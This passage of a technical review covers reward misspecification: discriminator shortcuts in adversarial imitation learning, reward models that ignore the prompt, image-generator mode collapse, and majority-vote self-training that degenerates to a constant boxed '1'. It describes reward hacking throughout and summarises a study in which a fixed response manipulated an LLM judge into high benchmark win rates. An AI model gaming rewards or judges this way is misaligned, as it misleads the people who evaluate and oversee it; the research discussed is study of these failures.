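*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* proposes learning this from the demonstrations. After an episode ends, the agent enters an absorbing state $s_a$, which it never leaves. The discriminator receives this state like any other, so the final step also earns the rewards that follow it:

$$R_T=r(s_T,a_T)+\gamma\,r(s_a)+\gamma^2\,r(s_a)+\gamma^3\,r(s_a)+\cdots$$

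An expert who finishes quickly spends more time in the absorbing state, so the discriminator now has information about episode length. In the three-state example, if the discriminator weights every visit by its discount, the direct path earns about 30.4 and the loop about 30.0. Most of each total comes from the absorbing state, which the direct path reaches two steps sooner.

The method also reuses old experience, which reduced interactions with the environment about tenfold. The experiments tested the absorbing state on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block or push it next to another. People had recorded 600 demonstrations in virtual reality. With GAIL's reward and no absorbing state, the agent failed completely, but the full method learned quickly.

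Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) provide stronger evidence in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks while varying over 50 design choices. In five of the tasks, episodes varied in length and longer ones generally meant better behaviour. Without an absorbing state, GAIL's reward formula did much better than the others on these tasks, as expected from survival bias. Its advantage disappeared when they added the absorbing state.

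The repair works less well when an episode can end in several ways. In the absorbing state, *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* sets a marker to 1 and everything else to 0, so success and failure lead to the same state. *Addressing reward bias* tested this in five grid worlds. In the first two, only reaching the goal ends the episode. In the other three, the agent can also end it by opening the wrong door, opening doors in the wrong order or touching lava. The table gives success rates over 60 test episodes, 20 from each of three training runs.

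| Reward | Empty room | Locked door | Four doors | Two doors in order | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| $\log D$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant negative, no demonstrations | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Learned absorbing state | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| $\log D-\log(1-D)$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

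The last row is the neutral reward the paper recommends, which is AIRL's formula with an ordinary discriminator. With four doors, the absorbing-state method did no better than opening a door at random. Its low scores may also reflect slower learning, because the paper's own version of the method did not reuse old experience. The neutral reward did best overall, but its lead over $\log D$ with four doors was about two test episodes.

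The paper's proof that neutral rewards prevent both looping and quitting assumes a discriminator that gives $+R$ for every expert action and $-R$ for every other action. The driving simulations show what can happen when a real discriminator also gives negative rewards for competent behaviour.

### Reward formulas in later comparisons

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) compared reward formulas on robot tasks with a fixed number of steps and on MinAtar, a set of small arcade games whose episodes vary in length. AIRL's formula slightly outperformed GAIL's on the robot tasks, but AIRL's formula and $\log D$ both did poorly on the games. Chirra and colleagues attribute the poor results on the games to mostly negative rewards, which encourage agents to end the game.

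Tests of less common reward formulas also fit the episode-length explanation. Agents trained with a reward based on the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, scored between 0.82 and 1.49 on the five robot tasks, where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the expert's score. On two arcade games, they scored −0.02 and −0.01. The games differ from the robot tasks in other ways too, so episode length may not explain the whole gap.

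Chirra and colleagues also used a language model to search for a better formula. After trying 200 candidates on one game, they selected

$$r(x)=\tfrac12\,\sigma(x)\,[\tanh(x)+1],\qquad x=\log D-\log(1-D)$$

where $\sigma(x)$ equals $D$. This reward stays between 0 and 1 and is almost zero for behaviour that is clearly not the expert's. GAIL's formula still gives noticeable rewards to nearly random behaviour. On the game used for the search, the new formula improved the score by 12.5% over GAIL. Since it is never negative, it should still have a survival bias, and the tests included no task in which finishing early was the goal.

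The best formula also depends on who gave the demonstrations. When Orsini and colleagues used an absorbing state, AIRL's formula did best with demonstrations from trained agents, but GAIL's did best with human ones. The people had decided when to stop, while the agent always had to act for 200 steps, so it may have been unable to match them exactly. In theory, AIRL's formula imposes an infinite penalty for visiting a state the expert never visits, whereas the divergence behind GAIL's formula cannot exceed $\log 2$. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this limit helps, but they had human demonstrations for only two tasks.

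### Discriminators that recognise irrelevant details

A discriminator can separate agent from expert perfectly and still provide a useless reward. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) studied this problem in simulated robot arms that learned from camera images, with 100 human demonstrations per task. At first, the discriminator can use relevant features, such as whether the arm is holding the block. As the agent improves, these features distinguish it less well from the expert, and the discriminator relies more on other differences. The agent often cannot control these other differences, so better behaviour no longer earns a better reward.

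One task was for a robot arm to lift a red block. A harder version added two blocks that were irrelevant to the task. The discriminator memorised the initial block positions in all 100 demonstrations and used them to identify the expert. When Żołna and colleagues started the agent's training episodes from those same positions, the agent learned much better. They also tested the discriminator on 25 new demonstrations. It scored the demonstrations it had trained on near 1 but the new ones below 0.5, which meant it classified them as the agent's.

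Their method, TRAIL, prevents the discriminator from using differences that appear before the task has begun. They collect the first ten frames of the expert's and the agent's episodes, when neither has done much. If the discriminator identifies the source of these frames with an accuracy of at least ½, TRAIL reverses its training objective on them:

$$\mathcal{L}=G(s_E,s_A)-\mathbf{1}_{\text{accuracy}\ge 1/2}\;G(\hat s_E,\hat s_A)$$

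Here $G$ is the usual discriminator objective, $s_E$ and $s_A$ are ordinary expert and agent frames, $\hat s_E$ and $\hat s_A$ are early frames, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The discriminator has to stop using block positions, lighting and the colour of the robot, but can still use whether the arm has lifted the block.

TRAIL also stops an agent's episode when the discriminator's score has stayed above its median for ten consecutive steps. Successful behaviour then remains rare in the agent's data, so the discriminator can still associate it with the expert. The table compares TRAIL to GAIL with the same early stopping. Scores are the approximate number of steps, out of 200, in which the block was lifted. Image distortion means randomly changing the colour, cropping and rotation of the discriminator's training images and adding noise to them.

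| Task | Image distortion | GAIL with early stopping | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Yes | 165 | 155 |
| Lift | No | 115 | 165 |
| Lift with extra blocks | Yes | 30 | 180 |
| Lift with extra blocks | No | 5 | 10 |

With extra blocks on the table, TRAIL needed both the constraint and the image distortion. On four tasks without deliberately added distractions, including stacking and insertion, TRAIL reached expert level while ordinary GAIL failed. When the expert's gripper was a different colour from the agent's, GAIL with early stopping got worse, but TRAIL did better than the expert.

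Żołna and colleagues tested an entirely uninformative discriminator by giving every expert frame a reward of 1 and every agent frame 0. The agent still reached about half of TRAIL's score on the simple lifting task, probably because its training memory also contained the rewarded demonstrations. With extra blocks, it scored below 5. This is mainly a failure of optimisation, since the agent could not satisfy the discriminator either.

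The constraint requires frames that differ only in irrelevant ways. Frames from a randomly acting robot worked about as well as early frames. Using 1 to 20 early frames gave good results, but performance gradually fell with more. The constraint might not cover a misleading detail that appears only later in an episode.

### Gradient penalties and information bottlenecks

More general remedies limit the discriminator without specifying which details are irrelevant. A gradient penalty, which wav2vec-U also used, limits how steeply the discriminator's output can change. An information bottleneck limits how much information the discriminator can use from each input.

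Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, used an encoder that turns each state $s$ into a noisy code $z$, and let the discriminator receive only the code. Training keeps the average information in the code below a limit $I_c$:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(E(z\mid s)\,\|\,r(z))\big]\le I_c$$

Here $E(z\mid s)$ is the distribution of codes for a state and $r(z)$ is a fixed bell-shaped distribution. Telling the agent from the expert perfectly takes one bit, so a limit of 0.5 forces the codes for their states to overlap. The discriminator's output then changes gradually as the agent improves. The weight on the limit adjusts during training because a small fixed weight gave the same results as GAIL and a large one led to worse final performance.

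In tests of the method, a simulated humanoid imitated recorded human movements, with one demonstration per skill. The table gives the average error of its joint angles in radians.

| Method | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spinkick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| Noise added to inputs | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
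| Bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Bottleneck and gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Hand-written reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Combining the bottleneck with the gradient penalty gave the best results on every skill except the backflip. When the demonstration was a video of a simulated runner, the bottleneck version learned to run but GAIL did not.

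Peng and colleagues also checked whether AIRL had learned a reward for reaching the goal or only one that fitted the training maze. They used the learned reward to train a new agent in a mirror image of the maze. In the harder of two mazes, this agent scored −0.2, compared with 153.2 for an expert. Adding the bottleneck raised the score to 74.0, and adding a gradient penalty as well raised it to 156.5.

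These limits may not stop a discriminator from using irrelevant details. A bottleneck might prevent it from memorising 100 block positions, which takes a lot of information, but detecting a different gripper colour takes very little. Żołna and colleagues argue that stronger general limits can worsen the problem when the irrelevant feature is the easier one to use. They tried spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer of the discriminator can amplify its input. GAIL with spectral normalisation did slightly better than plain GAIL but still failed when there were extra blocks on the table.

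Researchers also disagree about whether such limits are necessary when the discriminator receives positions and speeds instead of images. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) calls a limit on the discriminator's steepness indispensable for efficiently reaching expert performance on difficult control tasks. Orsini and colleagues got excellent results on four standard walking and running tasks without a limit, after tuning the other settings. Without a limit, the discriminator worked best with a learning rate at least 100 times lower than the agent's, and this slow learning may itself have acted as a limit. Limits did help on harder tasks. Spectral normalisation worked best overall. Gradient penalties did only slightly worse, matching dropout and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), two standard methods from supervised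 learning.

That ranking did not hold in arcade games. Chirra and colleagues tested GAIL's formula and their own with several limits, using settings from Orsini and colleagues' study. The scores are averages across three games.

| Limit on the discriminator | GAIL's formula | Discovered formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Bonus for uncertain outputs | 0.73 | 0.61 |
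| Spectral normalisation | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |

GAIL's reward formula performed worse with every limit on the discriminator, and worst with spectral normalisation. The settings for these limits came from continuous control, so tuning them for the games might have changed the ranking. The discovered formula performed better with weight decay or a gradient penalty than with no limit, so limits and reward formulas need to be tested together.

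## What happens when a reward model or judge pays no attention to the prompt?

A reward model can learn what preferred answers look like and ignore the prompt. It still fits its training data, because each pair of answers usually appears with only one prompt. A generator trained on this reward then gets a higher reward by producing the favoured style, whatever the prompt. Similarly, in imitation learning, a discriminator can recognise the expert by the position of a block that has nothing to do with the task.

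### Fitting preferences from the answer alone

Developers train a reward model on comparisons. For a prompt $x$, a person or another model marks one response as preferred, $y_w$, and the other as rejected, $y_l$. The Bradley-Terry model converts the two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the comparisons. It depends only on the gap between the two scores and falls as the gap grows.

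Suppose the training set has three comparisons, and the reward model simply gives 0.1 points per word.

| Prompt | Words in preferred response | Words in rejected response | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do vaccines work? | 120 | 40 | 8 | 0.0003 |
| Why is the sky blue? | 90 | 50 | 4 | 0.0181 |
| How do I boil an egg? | 100 | 30 | 7 | 0.0009 |

The model's average loss is 0.006, compared with 0.693 for guessing, although it never uses the prompt. If someone asks why the sky is blue and the candidates are a correct 50-word answer and the 120-word answer about vaccines, the model gives the vaccine answer a 99.9% probability of being preferred.

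Real preferences are less uniform, but length can still explain many of them. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* points out that people usually prefer more detailed responses, which also contain more words. If the two responses in every comparison differ in length by the same amount, and people prefer the longer one 80% of the time, the best reward based on length alone has a loss of 0.500 and ranks 80% of the pairs correctly.

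In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a strong public reward model, by replacing the prompts in its training data with random ones. The reward gaps between preferred and rejected responses stayed centred on their original values. The pix2pix discriminator had a similar fault, accepting real photographs paired with the wrong label maps.

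Such a reward changes the goal of reinforcement learning. If $r$ depends only on the response and there is no KL penalty, the best policy gives every prompt the same top-scoring response. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

so whatever link remains between prompt and response comes from the reference model. Suppose the reference model answers the question about the sky correctly 99% of the time and talks about vaccines 1% of the time. With the gap of 7 points from the example, the trained policy talks about vaccines 4% of the time at $\beta=5$, 25% at $\beta=2$ and 92% at $\beta=1$.

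Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this fault, and so can some robustness tests. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Auditor* that accuracy on fixed test sets hides weaknesses that appear when users make typing errors or responses come in another format. Their method measures the reward model's confidence in each preference before and after such a change, then tests whether the average drop is larger than expected by chance. This helps find unstable models, but a reward model that ignores the prompt would pass every test that alters only the prompt, because its confidence would not change. Replacing the prompt with an unrelated one tests whether the model uses the prompt, since a good model's scores should then change.

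### Separating the prompt-free reward

Mao and colleagues split the reward into a prompt-related part $r_1$ and a prompt-free part $r_2$, which depends only on the response. Since only gaps affect the preference, they split the gap:

$$\Delta r(x,y_w,y_l)=\Delta r_1(x,y_w,y_l)+\Delta r_2(y_w,y_l)$$

A few extreme scores can dominate the result if $r_2$ is found by averaging each response's reward over many prompts. In their example, one response scores a million on 0.1% of prompts and zero on the rest, where a second response scores 1. The first has a much higher average, although the second scores higher on 99.9% of prompts.

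Mao and colleagues place conditions on the preferences that $r_1$ and $r_2$ imply. The preference implied by $r_1$ must share no information with the model's overall preference between the two responses, taken across prompts. The preference implied by $r_2$ must contain nothing beyond that overall preference. Setting $\Delta r_1$ to plus infinity and $\Delta r_2$ to minus infinity everywhere satisfies both conditions trivially, because the implied preferences are then constant and carry no information. Mao and colleagues exclude this solution by also maximising the entropy of the prompt-related preference, the one implied by $r_1$.

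The solution is to choose $\Delta r_2$ so that, once it is subtracted, neither response has an advantage across prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x,y_w,y_l)-\Delta r_2(y_w,y_l)\big)\big]=\tfrac12$$

The left side falls steadily as $\Delta r_2$ rises, so a binary search can find $\Delta r_2$ without training another model. For example, suppose the gap is 3 with the correct prompt, and there are two other equally likely prompts. If the gap is also 3 with those, then $\Delta r_2=3$ and $\Delta r_1=0$, so the preference doesn't depend on the prompt. If the gaps with the other prompts are 0 and −3, then $\Delta r_2=0$ and the whole gap of 3 is prompt-related.

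The average should give more weight to prompts that could plausibly have produced the two responses. Mao and colleagues calculate these weights when the responses come from a language model whose probabilities are available. Otherwise, they give the correct prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among randomly chosen prompts, so the estimate depends partly on an arbitrary setting.

The method uses the result to choose which comparisons to train on. At each step, it calculates $\Delta r_2$ for a batch of comparisons, divides them into a low and a high group, and updates the reward model only on the low group. Comparisons in the high group return to the pool a limited number of times. If the model has started to favour long responses, comparisons in which people preferred the shorter response have a low $\Delta r_2$, so the model trains on them first, which counteracts the bias.

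The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can identify the better of two responses. Guessing would score 50%. The first two rows use a small model and datasets that Mao and colleagues built to encourage the fault. In the length-biased set, 80% of preferred responses are longer. The contradictory set adds copies of comparisons in which the preference is reversed and the prompt ends with a request for a longer or shorter response. Only a model that uses the prompt can fit both versions.

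| Training data and model | Ordinary training | RRM | Prioritised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-biased, Llama 1B | 50.6% | – | 55.8% |
| Contradictory, Llama 1B | 46.4% | – | 51.6% |
| General preferences, Llama 8B | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| General preferences, Mistral 7B | 66% | 70% | 75% |

RRM, an earlier method, adds artificial prompt-response pairs to the data, much as Boulahbal and colleagues added mismatched pairs to pix2pix. On the contradictory data, prioritised training almost matched the 52.0% that the small model reached without the reversed copies. But on the hard chat questions in RewardBench, the model trained on length-biased data improved only from 29.8% to 31.1%, still well below chance.

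The larger models gained more, but RewardBench measures accuracy and only indirectly shows whether a model uses the prompt. The reward model also selected better responses. When it chose the best of 32 responses from an 8B Llama model, the chosen responses had a length-controlled win rate of 44.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with an automatic judge, compared with 35.8% for ordinary reward training and 41.1% for RRM.

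Mao and colleagues use their estimate of $r_1$ to choose training examples but not to score responses, because the split assumes that a model's reward is the sum of the two parts, which may not hold for a real model.

### Recovering the prompt from the response

If a response addresses its prompt, it should reveal roughly what the prompt asked. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a training signal called CARP in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. They assume that a response combines the intention behind the prompt with stylistic artefacts, such as padding or flattery, that don't depend on the prompt.

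CARP first trains a decoder to recover the prompt's embedding $e(x)$, taken from the middle of a language model. The decoder receives $u(y)$, a sparse description of the response in which only 192 features are active. The recovery error is

$$s(x,y)=\|L\,u(y)+b-e(x)\|^2$$

where $L$ and $b$ are the decoder's parameters. Each of the 20,000 training prompts has four responses from different sources. Their styles differ but they address the same request, so the decoder does best by relying on what they have in common.

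Lu and colleagues tested the decoder on 300 preferred responses and rewritten versions that kept the content but added length or flattery. The decoder's error was lower on the original in 87.7% of cases. This fell to 79.3% with one response per prompt, and increasing the number of prompts to 80,000, still with one response each, raised it only to 83.3%. Varied responses to the same prompt therefore helped more than the same number of responses to different prompts.

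The decoder's error in recovering the prompt was lower for the preferred response than for the rejected one in 48.7% of cases, which is no better than chance. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the error provides information that human labels lack. It also means that the error cannot replace those labels, because a false answer on the right subject can make the prompt as easy to recover as a true one.

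They freeze the decoder and add the errors to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)+k\,[s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)]\big)$$

In theory, the reward that minimises this loss equals the ordinary one minus $k\,s(x,y)$, so a response scores higher if it makes the prompt easier to recover. In practice, the term may act more like a filter of comparisons. For the larger model, $k$ is 64,000, so an error difference of 0.001 shifts the gap by 64 points, far beyond the range in which $\sigma$ changes noticeably. A comparison then trains the model at full strength if the preferred response has the lower error, and hardly at all if its error is slightly higher. Prioritised training also selects comparisons, but with a different test.

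Safety needs an exception because a refusal may reveal little about a harmful request, while a dangerous answer follows the request closely. Lu and colleagues therefore switch off the extra term when the preferred response's error is more than 0.005 higher than the rejected response's, which affects about 7% of comparisons. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

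| Training | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.4% | 63.4% | 89.7% | 82.9% | 83.2% |
| RRM | 97.2% | 68.0% | 81.0% | 91.4% | 85.9% |
| CARP | 94.7% | 68.9% | 88.2% | 89.9% | 86.8% |

CARP's lead over RRM is less than one percentage point, and Lu and colleagues had to adapt RRM to their type of reward model. With a 2-billion-parameter model, RRM had the highest weighted average at 75.5%, compared with 74.5% for CARP and 72.5% for ordinary training. Even with the exception, safety accuracy fell by 1.5 points for the larger model and 4.2 points for the smaller one.

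Lu and colleagues measured the fault more directly in two further tests with the larger model. The first compared long and short versions of the same response, and a score of 50% meant that length made no difference. Ordinary training scored 24.6% and CARP 48.0%, so CARP removed most of the length bias. In the second test, both versions were long but one drifted off the subject. The ordinary model rated the relevant version higher in 50.0% of cases and the CARP model in 64.2%, so the CARP model still rated the off-topic version higher more than a third of the time. When the reward model was used to choose the best of eight responses, CARP raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 only slightly, from 48.3% to 49.9%, with slightly shorter responses.

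CARP resembles the reconstruction losses used in image translation, but it only has to recover a summary of the prompt, while CycleGAN has to recover every pixel of the source, which rewards hidden codes. CARP also freezes the decoder before training the reward model, so the two cannot develop a private code together. A language model trained against this reward could still exploit it, for example by restating the question in every answer. The published tests used the reward to choose among eight ordinary responses, which optimizes against it far less strongly than reinforcement learning would, so they do not show how well it would resist such exploitation.

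### One response to every instruction

Automatic benchmarks use a language model instead of human raters to judge responses. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a judge would give a high win rate to a "null model", a program that returns the same response to every instruction. Human raters would give it a win rate of zero.

The judge, GPT-4-1106-Preview, compares a model's responses to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0 with those of a reference model. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long responses. The table compares the best fixed response with the best verified models as of October 2024.

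| Benchmark | Best verified model | Fixed response |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 57.5% | 86.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 82.6% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 8.96 | 9.55 |

The fixed response succeeded by interfering with how the judge read the evaluation form, so that the judge no longer compared the actual answers. Zheng and colleagues had first tried responses containing self-praise or claims to meet the judging criteria. These won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, so the judge was not simply ignoring the instructions. They refined the successful response by automated search on a public set of instructions, without using those in the benchmarks, and it worked on all three benchmarks.

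A null model is a deliberate attack on a judge that normally uses the instruction, whereas the fault in the reward models above arises by accident from ordinary training data. In both cases, the score does not depend on whether the response answers the question.

Correcting for length, which is meant to stop judges from favouring long responses, made this exploit more effective. It raised the fixed response's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5% because the response was short.

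These figures are for a judge from 2023, and current judges may perform differently. A benchmark can easily detect identical responses to different instructions, but Zheng and colleagues warn that an attacker could use a language model to write cheating responses that are harder to detect. A more general check would be to also judge each response against an instruction it wasn't written for. A genuine answer should lose most of those comparisons, while a fixed response would do equally well with either instruction.

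### Image generators that converge on the rewarded style

Developers also train image generators on reward models that predict which pictures people will like. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, a survey by Liu, He and Li (2026), reports that these reward models tend to give higher scores to certain styles, compositions and colour schemes. Generators trained on them gradually converge on that narrow range. Late in training, the reward can keep rising while colours become oversaturated, visible flaws appear and the style becomes monotonous. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this loss of variety "preference mode collapse".

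The usual training method, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, may strengthen this effect. It generates a group of images for one prompt, scores each image $i$ with a reward $r_i$, and computes an advantage:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely. If all the images in a group match the prompt equally well, the prompt-related part of the reward cancels out, leaving only the preference for a style. Suppose four images have the same prompt-matching score and style scores of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Style scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 would give the same advantages, because the formula divides by the spread. Once the generator has learned to follow the prompts, a slight preference for one style can therefore affect training as strongly as a large one.

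Reward training does not have to weaken the link to the prompt. According to the survey, Flow-GRPO, which brought GRPO to this kind of image generator, raised accuracy on GenEval from 63% to 95%. GenEval checks whether an image contains what the prompt describes, such as the right number of objects. Whether training weakens the link depends on how much of the reward measures the match to the prompt and how much measures general appeal.

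Liu, He and Li describe several ways of preserving variety:

| Method | Main change | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| DiverseGRPO | Adds a bonus for images unlike most others in the group | 13–18% more diversity at similar quality |
| DRIFT | Varies the wording of prompts, avoids extreme rewards and rewards wider coverage | 9–43% more diversity at equal alignment |
| DisCo | Penalises similar faces within a picture of several people | Unique-face accuracy of 98.6%, up from below 50% |

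DiverseGRPO clusters similar images generated for the same prompt and adds $\lambda/|C_i|$ to each image's reward, where $|C_i|$ is the size of the image's cluster and $\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus. Images in smaller clusters therefore earn more. This encourages variety among images for the same prompt, but the bonus does not depend on whether different prompts give different images. Measures of variety failed to detect the template collapse in *RAGEN-2* for the same reason. A generator could earn a diversity bonus by choosing from the same ten pictures for every prompt, although the rest of the reward might prevent this.

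The survey also covers DDRL, which keeps the generator close to a collection of real images through the penalty $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. The usual KL penalty averages over the generator's own outputs, so it can stay moderate even if many kinds of image have disappeared from those outputs. DDRL's penalty averages over the real images and becomes very large if the generator gives some of them almost no probability.

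D²-Align, the method in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse*, corrects the reward model's bias toward a favoured style. It learns a direction in the reward model's internal representation that corresponds to that style, freezes it, and uses it to correct the reward during training. A single direction suits a bias that is the same for every prompt, which is what a prompt-free reward would produce, but it may be less suitable for a bias that changes with the subject.

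The same work introduces DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts, with 800 in each of four categories. Each prompt names a specific attribute, so the set tests whether a generator can still produce the range of images that people ask for. This is a closer measure of how much the output depends on the prompt than the diversity among images generated from a single prompt.

### A video reward model that relied on its own reasoning

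Some reward models write out their reasoning before giving a score. These models can also neglect the input by basing the score only on the written reasoning. *Think, then Score* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addressed this risk in DeScore, a reward model that judges whether a generated video matches its text prompt.

DeScore uses a video-capable language model that receives the prompt and the video and writes an analysis. A small scoring layer then converts the model's internal state into one number. The first stage of training uses prepared analyses and fits the scores to human preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss. Wang and colleagues kept only the analyses whose conclusions agreed with the human labels.

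That filtering probably encouraged the shortcut. If the analysis always points to the right answer, the scoring layer can achieve a low loss by using only the analysis's conclusion and not the video. This stops working when the model writes its own analysis of a new video and makes a mistake.

The remedy is to randomly remove the analysis during training, so that the model sometimes has to score from the video and prompt alone. The table shows how often each version agreed with human preferences after the first stage. The first set of videos resembles the training data. GenAI and VideoGen-Bench contain videos from other collections, and their figures exclude ties.

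| Version | Similar videos | GenAI | VideoGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No written analysis | 58.8% | 58.5% | 58.9% |
| Analysis always present | 61.5% | 63.6% | 65.4% |
| Analysis sometimes removed | 65.6% | 68.5% | 67.2% |

Removing the analysis at random improved accuracy on all three sets, by 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points. There is weaker evidence that it did so by reducing the model's reliance on the analysis. Wang and colleagues show an example of the 150 pieces of input that most influenced the score, as measured by the model's attention. With random removal, these included more of the video and prompt. But hiding part of the input can also improve a network by reducing overfitting. A more direct test would be to give the model an analysis of a different video and measure how much the score changes.

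The second stage uses GRPO to improve the model's own analyses and continues to train the score on human preferences. Improving the analyses did not by itself produce better scores. Without the continued score training, accuracy on VideoGen-Bench was 64.8%, compared with 76.8% for the full method.

Wang and colleagues then used DeScore to train a video generator, Wan-2.1. With one training method, its aesthetic quality score rose from 0.547 to 0.645 and its image quality score from 0.669 to 0.706. Subject consistency, background consistency and the amount of motion also improved. None of these five measures uses the prompt, so they cannot show whether the generator followed prompts more closely. The evidence that it did is a set of example videos, in which the trained generator matched the prompts better than the original did.

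## Why does rewarding a model for agreeing with itself lead to one answer for every question?

A language model can train without correct answers by using the majority vote among its own answers as the label. The reward measures how well its answers to one question agree, so a model that gives the same answer to every question gets the same reward as one that answers them all correctly. Accuracy often rises at first because the majority answer is right more often than a single sample. Whether accuracy later collapses depends mainly on the number of training questions, the model's initial confidence and the source of the labels.

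### How a model grades its own answers

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, describe the procedure, which they call self-rewarded training:

1. The model writes $n$ solutions to a prompt, each ending in a final answer.
2. A program groups the solutions by final answer and takes the most common answer, $\hat a$, as the label.
3. Each solution $y$ earns a self-consistency reward of $r(y)=\mathbf{1}[\text{answer}(y)=\hat a]$, which is 1 if it agrees with the label and 0 otherwise.
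4. A reinforcement-learning update makes the rewarded solutions more likely.

Other researchers call this test-time reinforcement learning when the model trains on the same questions that it has to answer.

Suppose 14 of 32 solutions end in 204, 10 end in 102 and the rest are scattered. The 14 solutions that end in 204 each earn 1 and the others earn 0, so the average reward is 14/32, or 0.44. If 102 had been the most common answer, it would have earned the reward instead. The average reward for a prompt is the share of solutions that give the most common answer, so it reaches 1 only when all the solutions agree.

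A model earns this maximum if it solves every problem every time, but also if it answers "1" to every prompt, or if it always gives the same wrong answer to a given prompt and a different one to each other prompt. The objective is therefore flawed in the strict sense. Finding a fixed response that fooled GPT-4 took an automated search, but here any fixed answer works. The KL penalty hardly helps at the weight of 0.001 that Shafayat and colleagues used, because raising the average reward from 0.44 to 1 would outweigh a divergence of up to 560 nats per solution.

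### Early gains, then a boxed "1"

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, using 32 solutions per prompt. They compared it on recent competition problems with the same model trained on true answers. At its best, self-rewarded training roughly doubled the original model's accuracy. On two of the three training collections, it did about as well as training on true answers.

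The third collection, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy at first rose as fast as it did in training on true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final level reached with true answers, and then fell. As accuracy fell, the reward and the divergence from the original model both jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model answered unrelated prompts with a few near-random words and a boxed "1". One complete response was the word "espionage" followed by a dash and the boxed "1".

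Because the reward depends only on the final answer, the text before the boxed answer can turn into nonsense, but it can also stay sensible. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows a model trained with majority-vote rewards that correctly simplified a continued fraction to 109/33, added 109 and 33 to get 142, and then boxed "0".

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was early stopping, for which they used true answers to 1% of the DAPO problems to find when accuracy peaked. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so a small labelled sample was enough to choose the stopping point.

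The second fix was to compute all the majority labels once, with the original model, and keep them fixed. Training became much more stable and reached a similar accuracy. A constant answer earns a reward only on problems whose stored label matches it, so it is no longer an optimum. However, the labels cannot improve as the model does.

The third approach was to train on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems. Choosing the problems on which the model's answers agreed most before training, which requires no true answers, worked about as well as choosing those it most often solved. Accuracy did not collapse in three passes through the data, and it approached the level reached by training on all of DAPO with true answers. The reward quickly levelled off near 0.9, which left little to gain from further agreement. Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might still lead to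 collapse.

### Collapse on a single question

A model can also settle on one answer to each question while giving different answers to different questions. This is useful if the answer it initially gave most often is right, but harmful if that answer is wrong.

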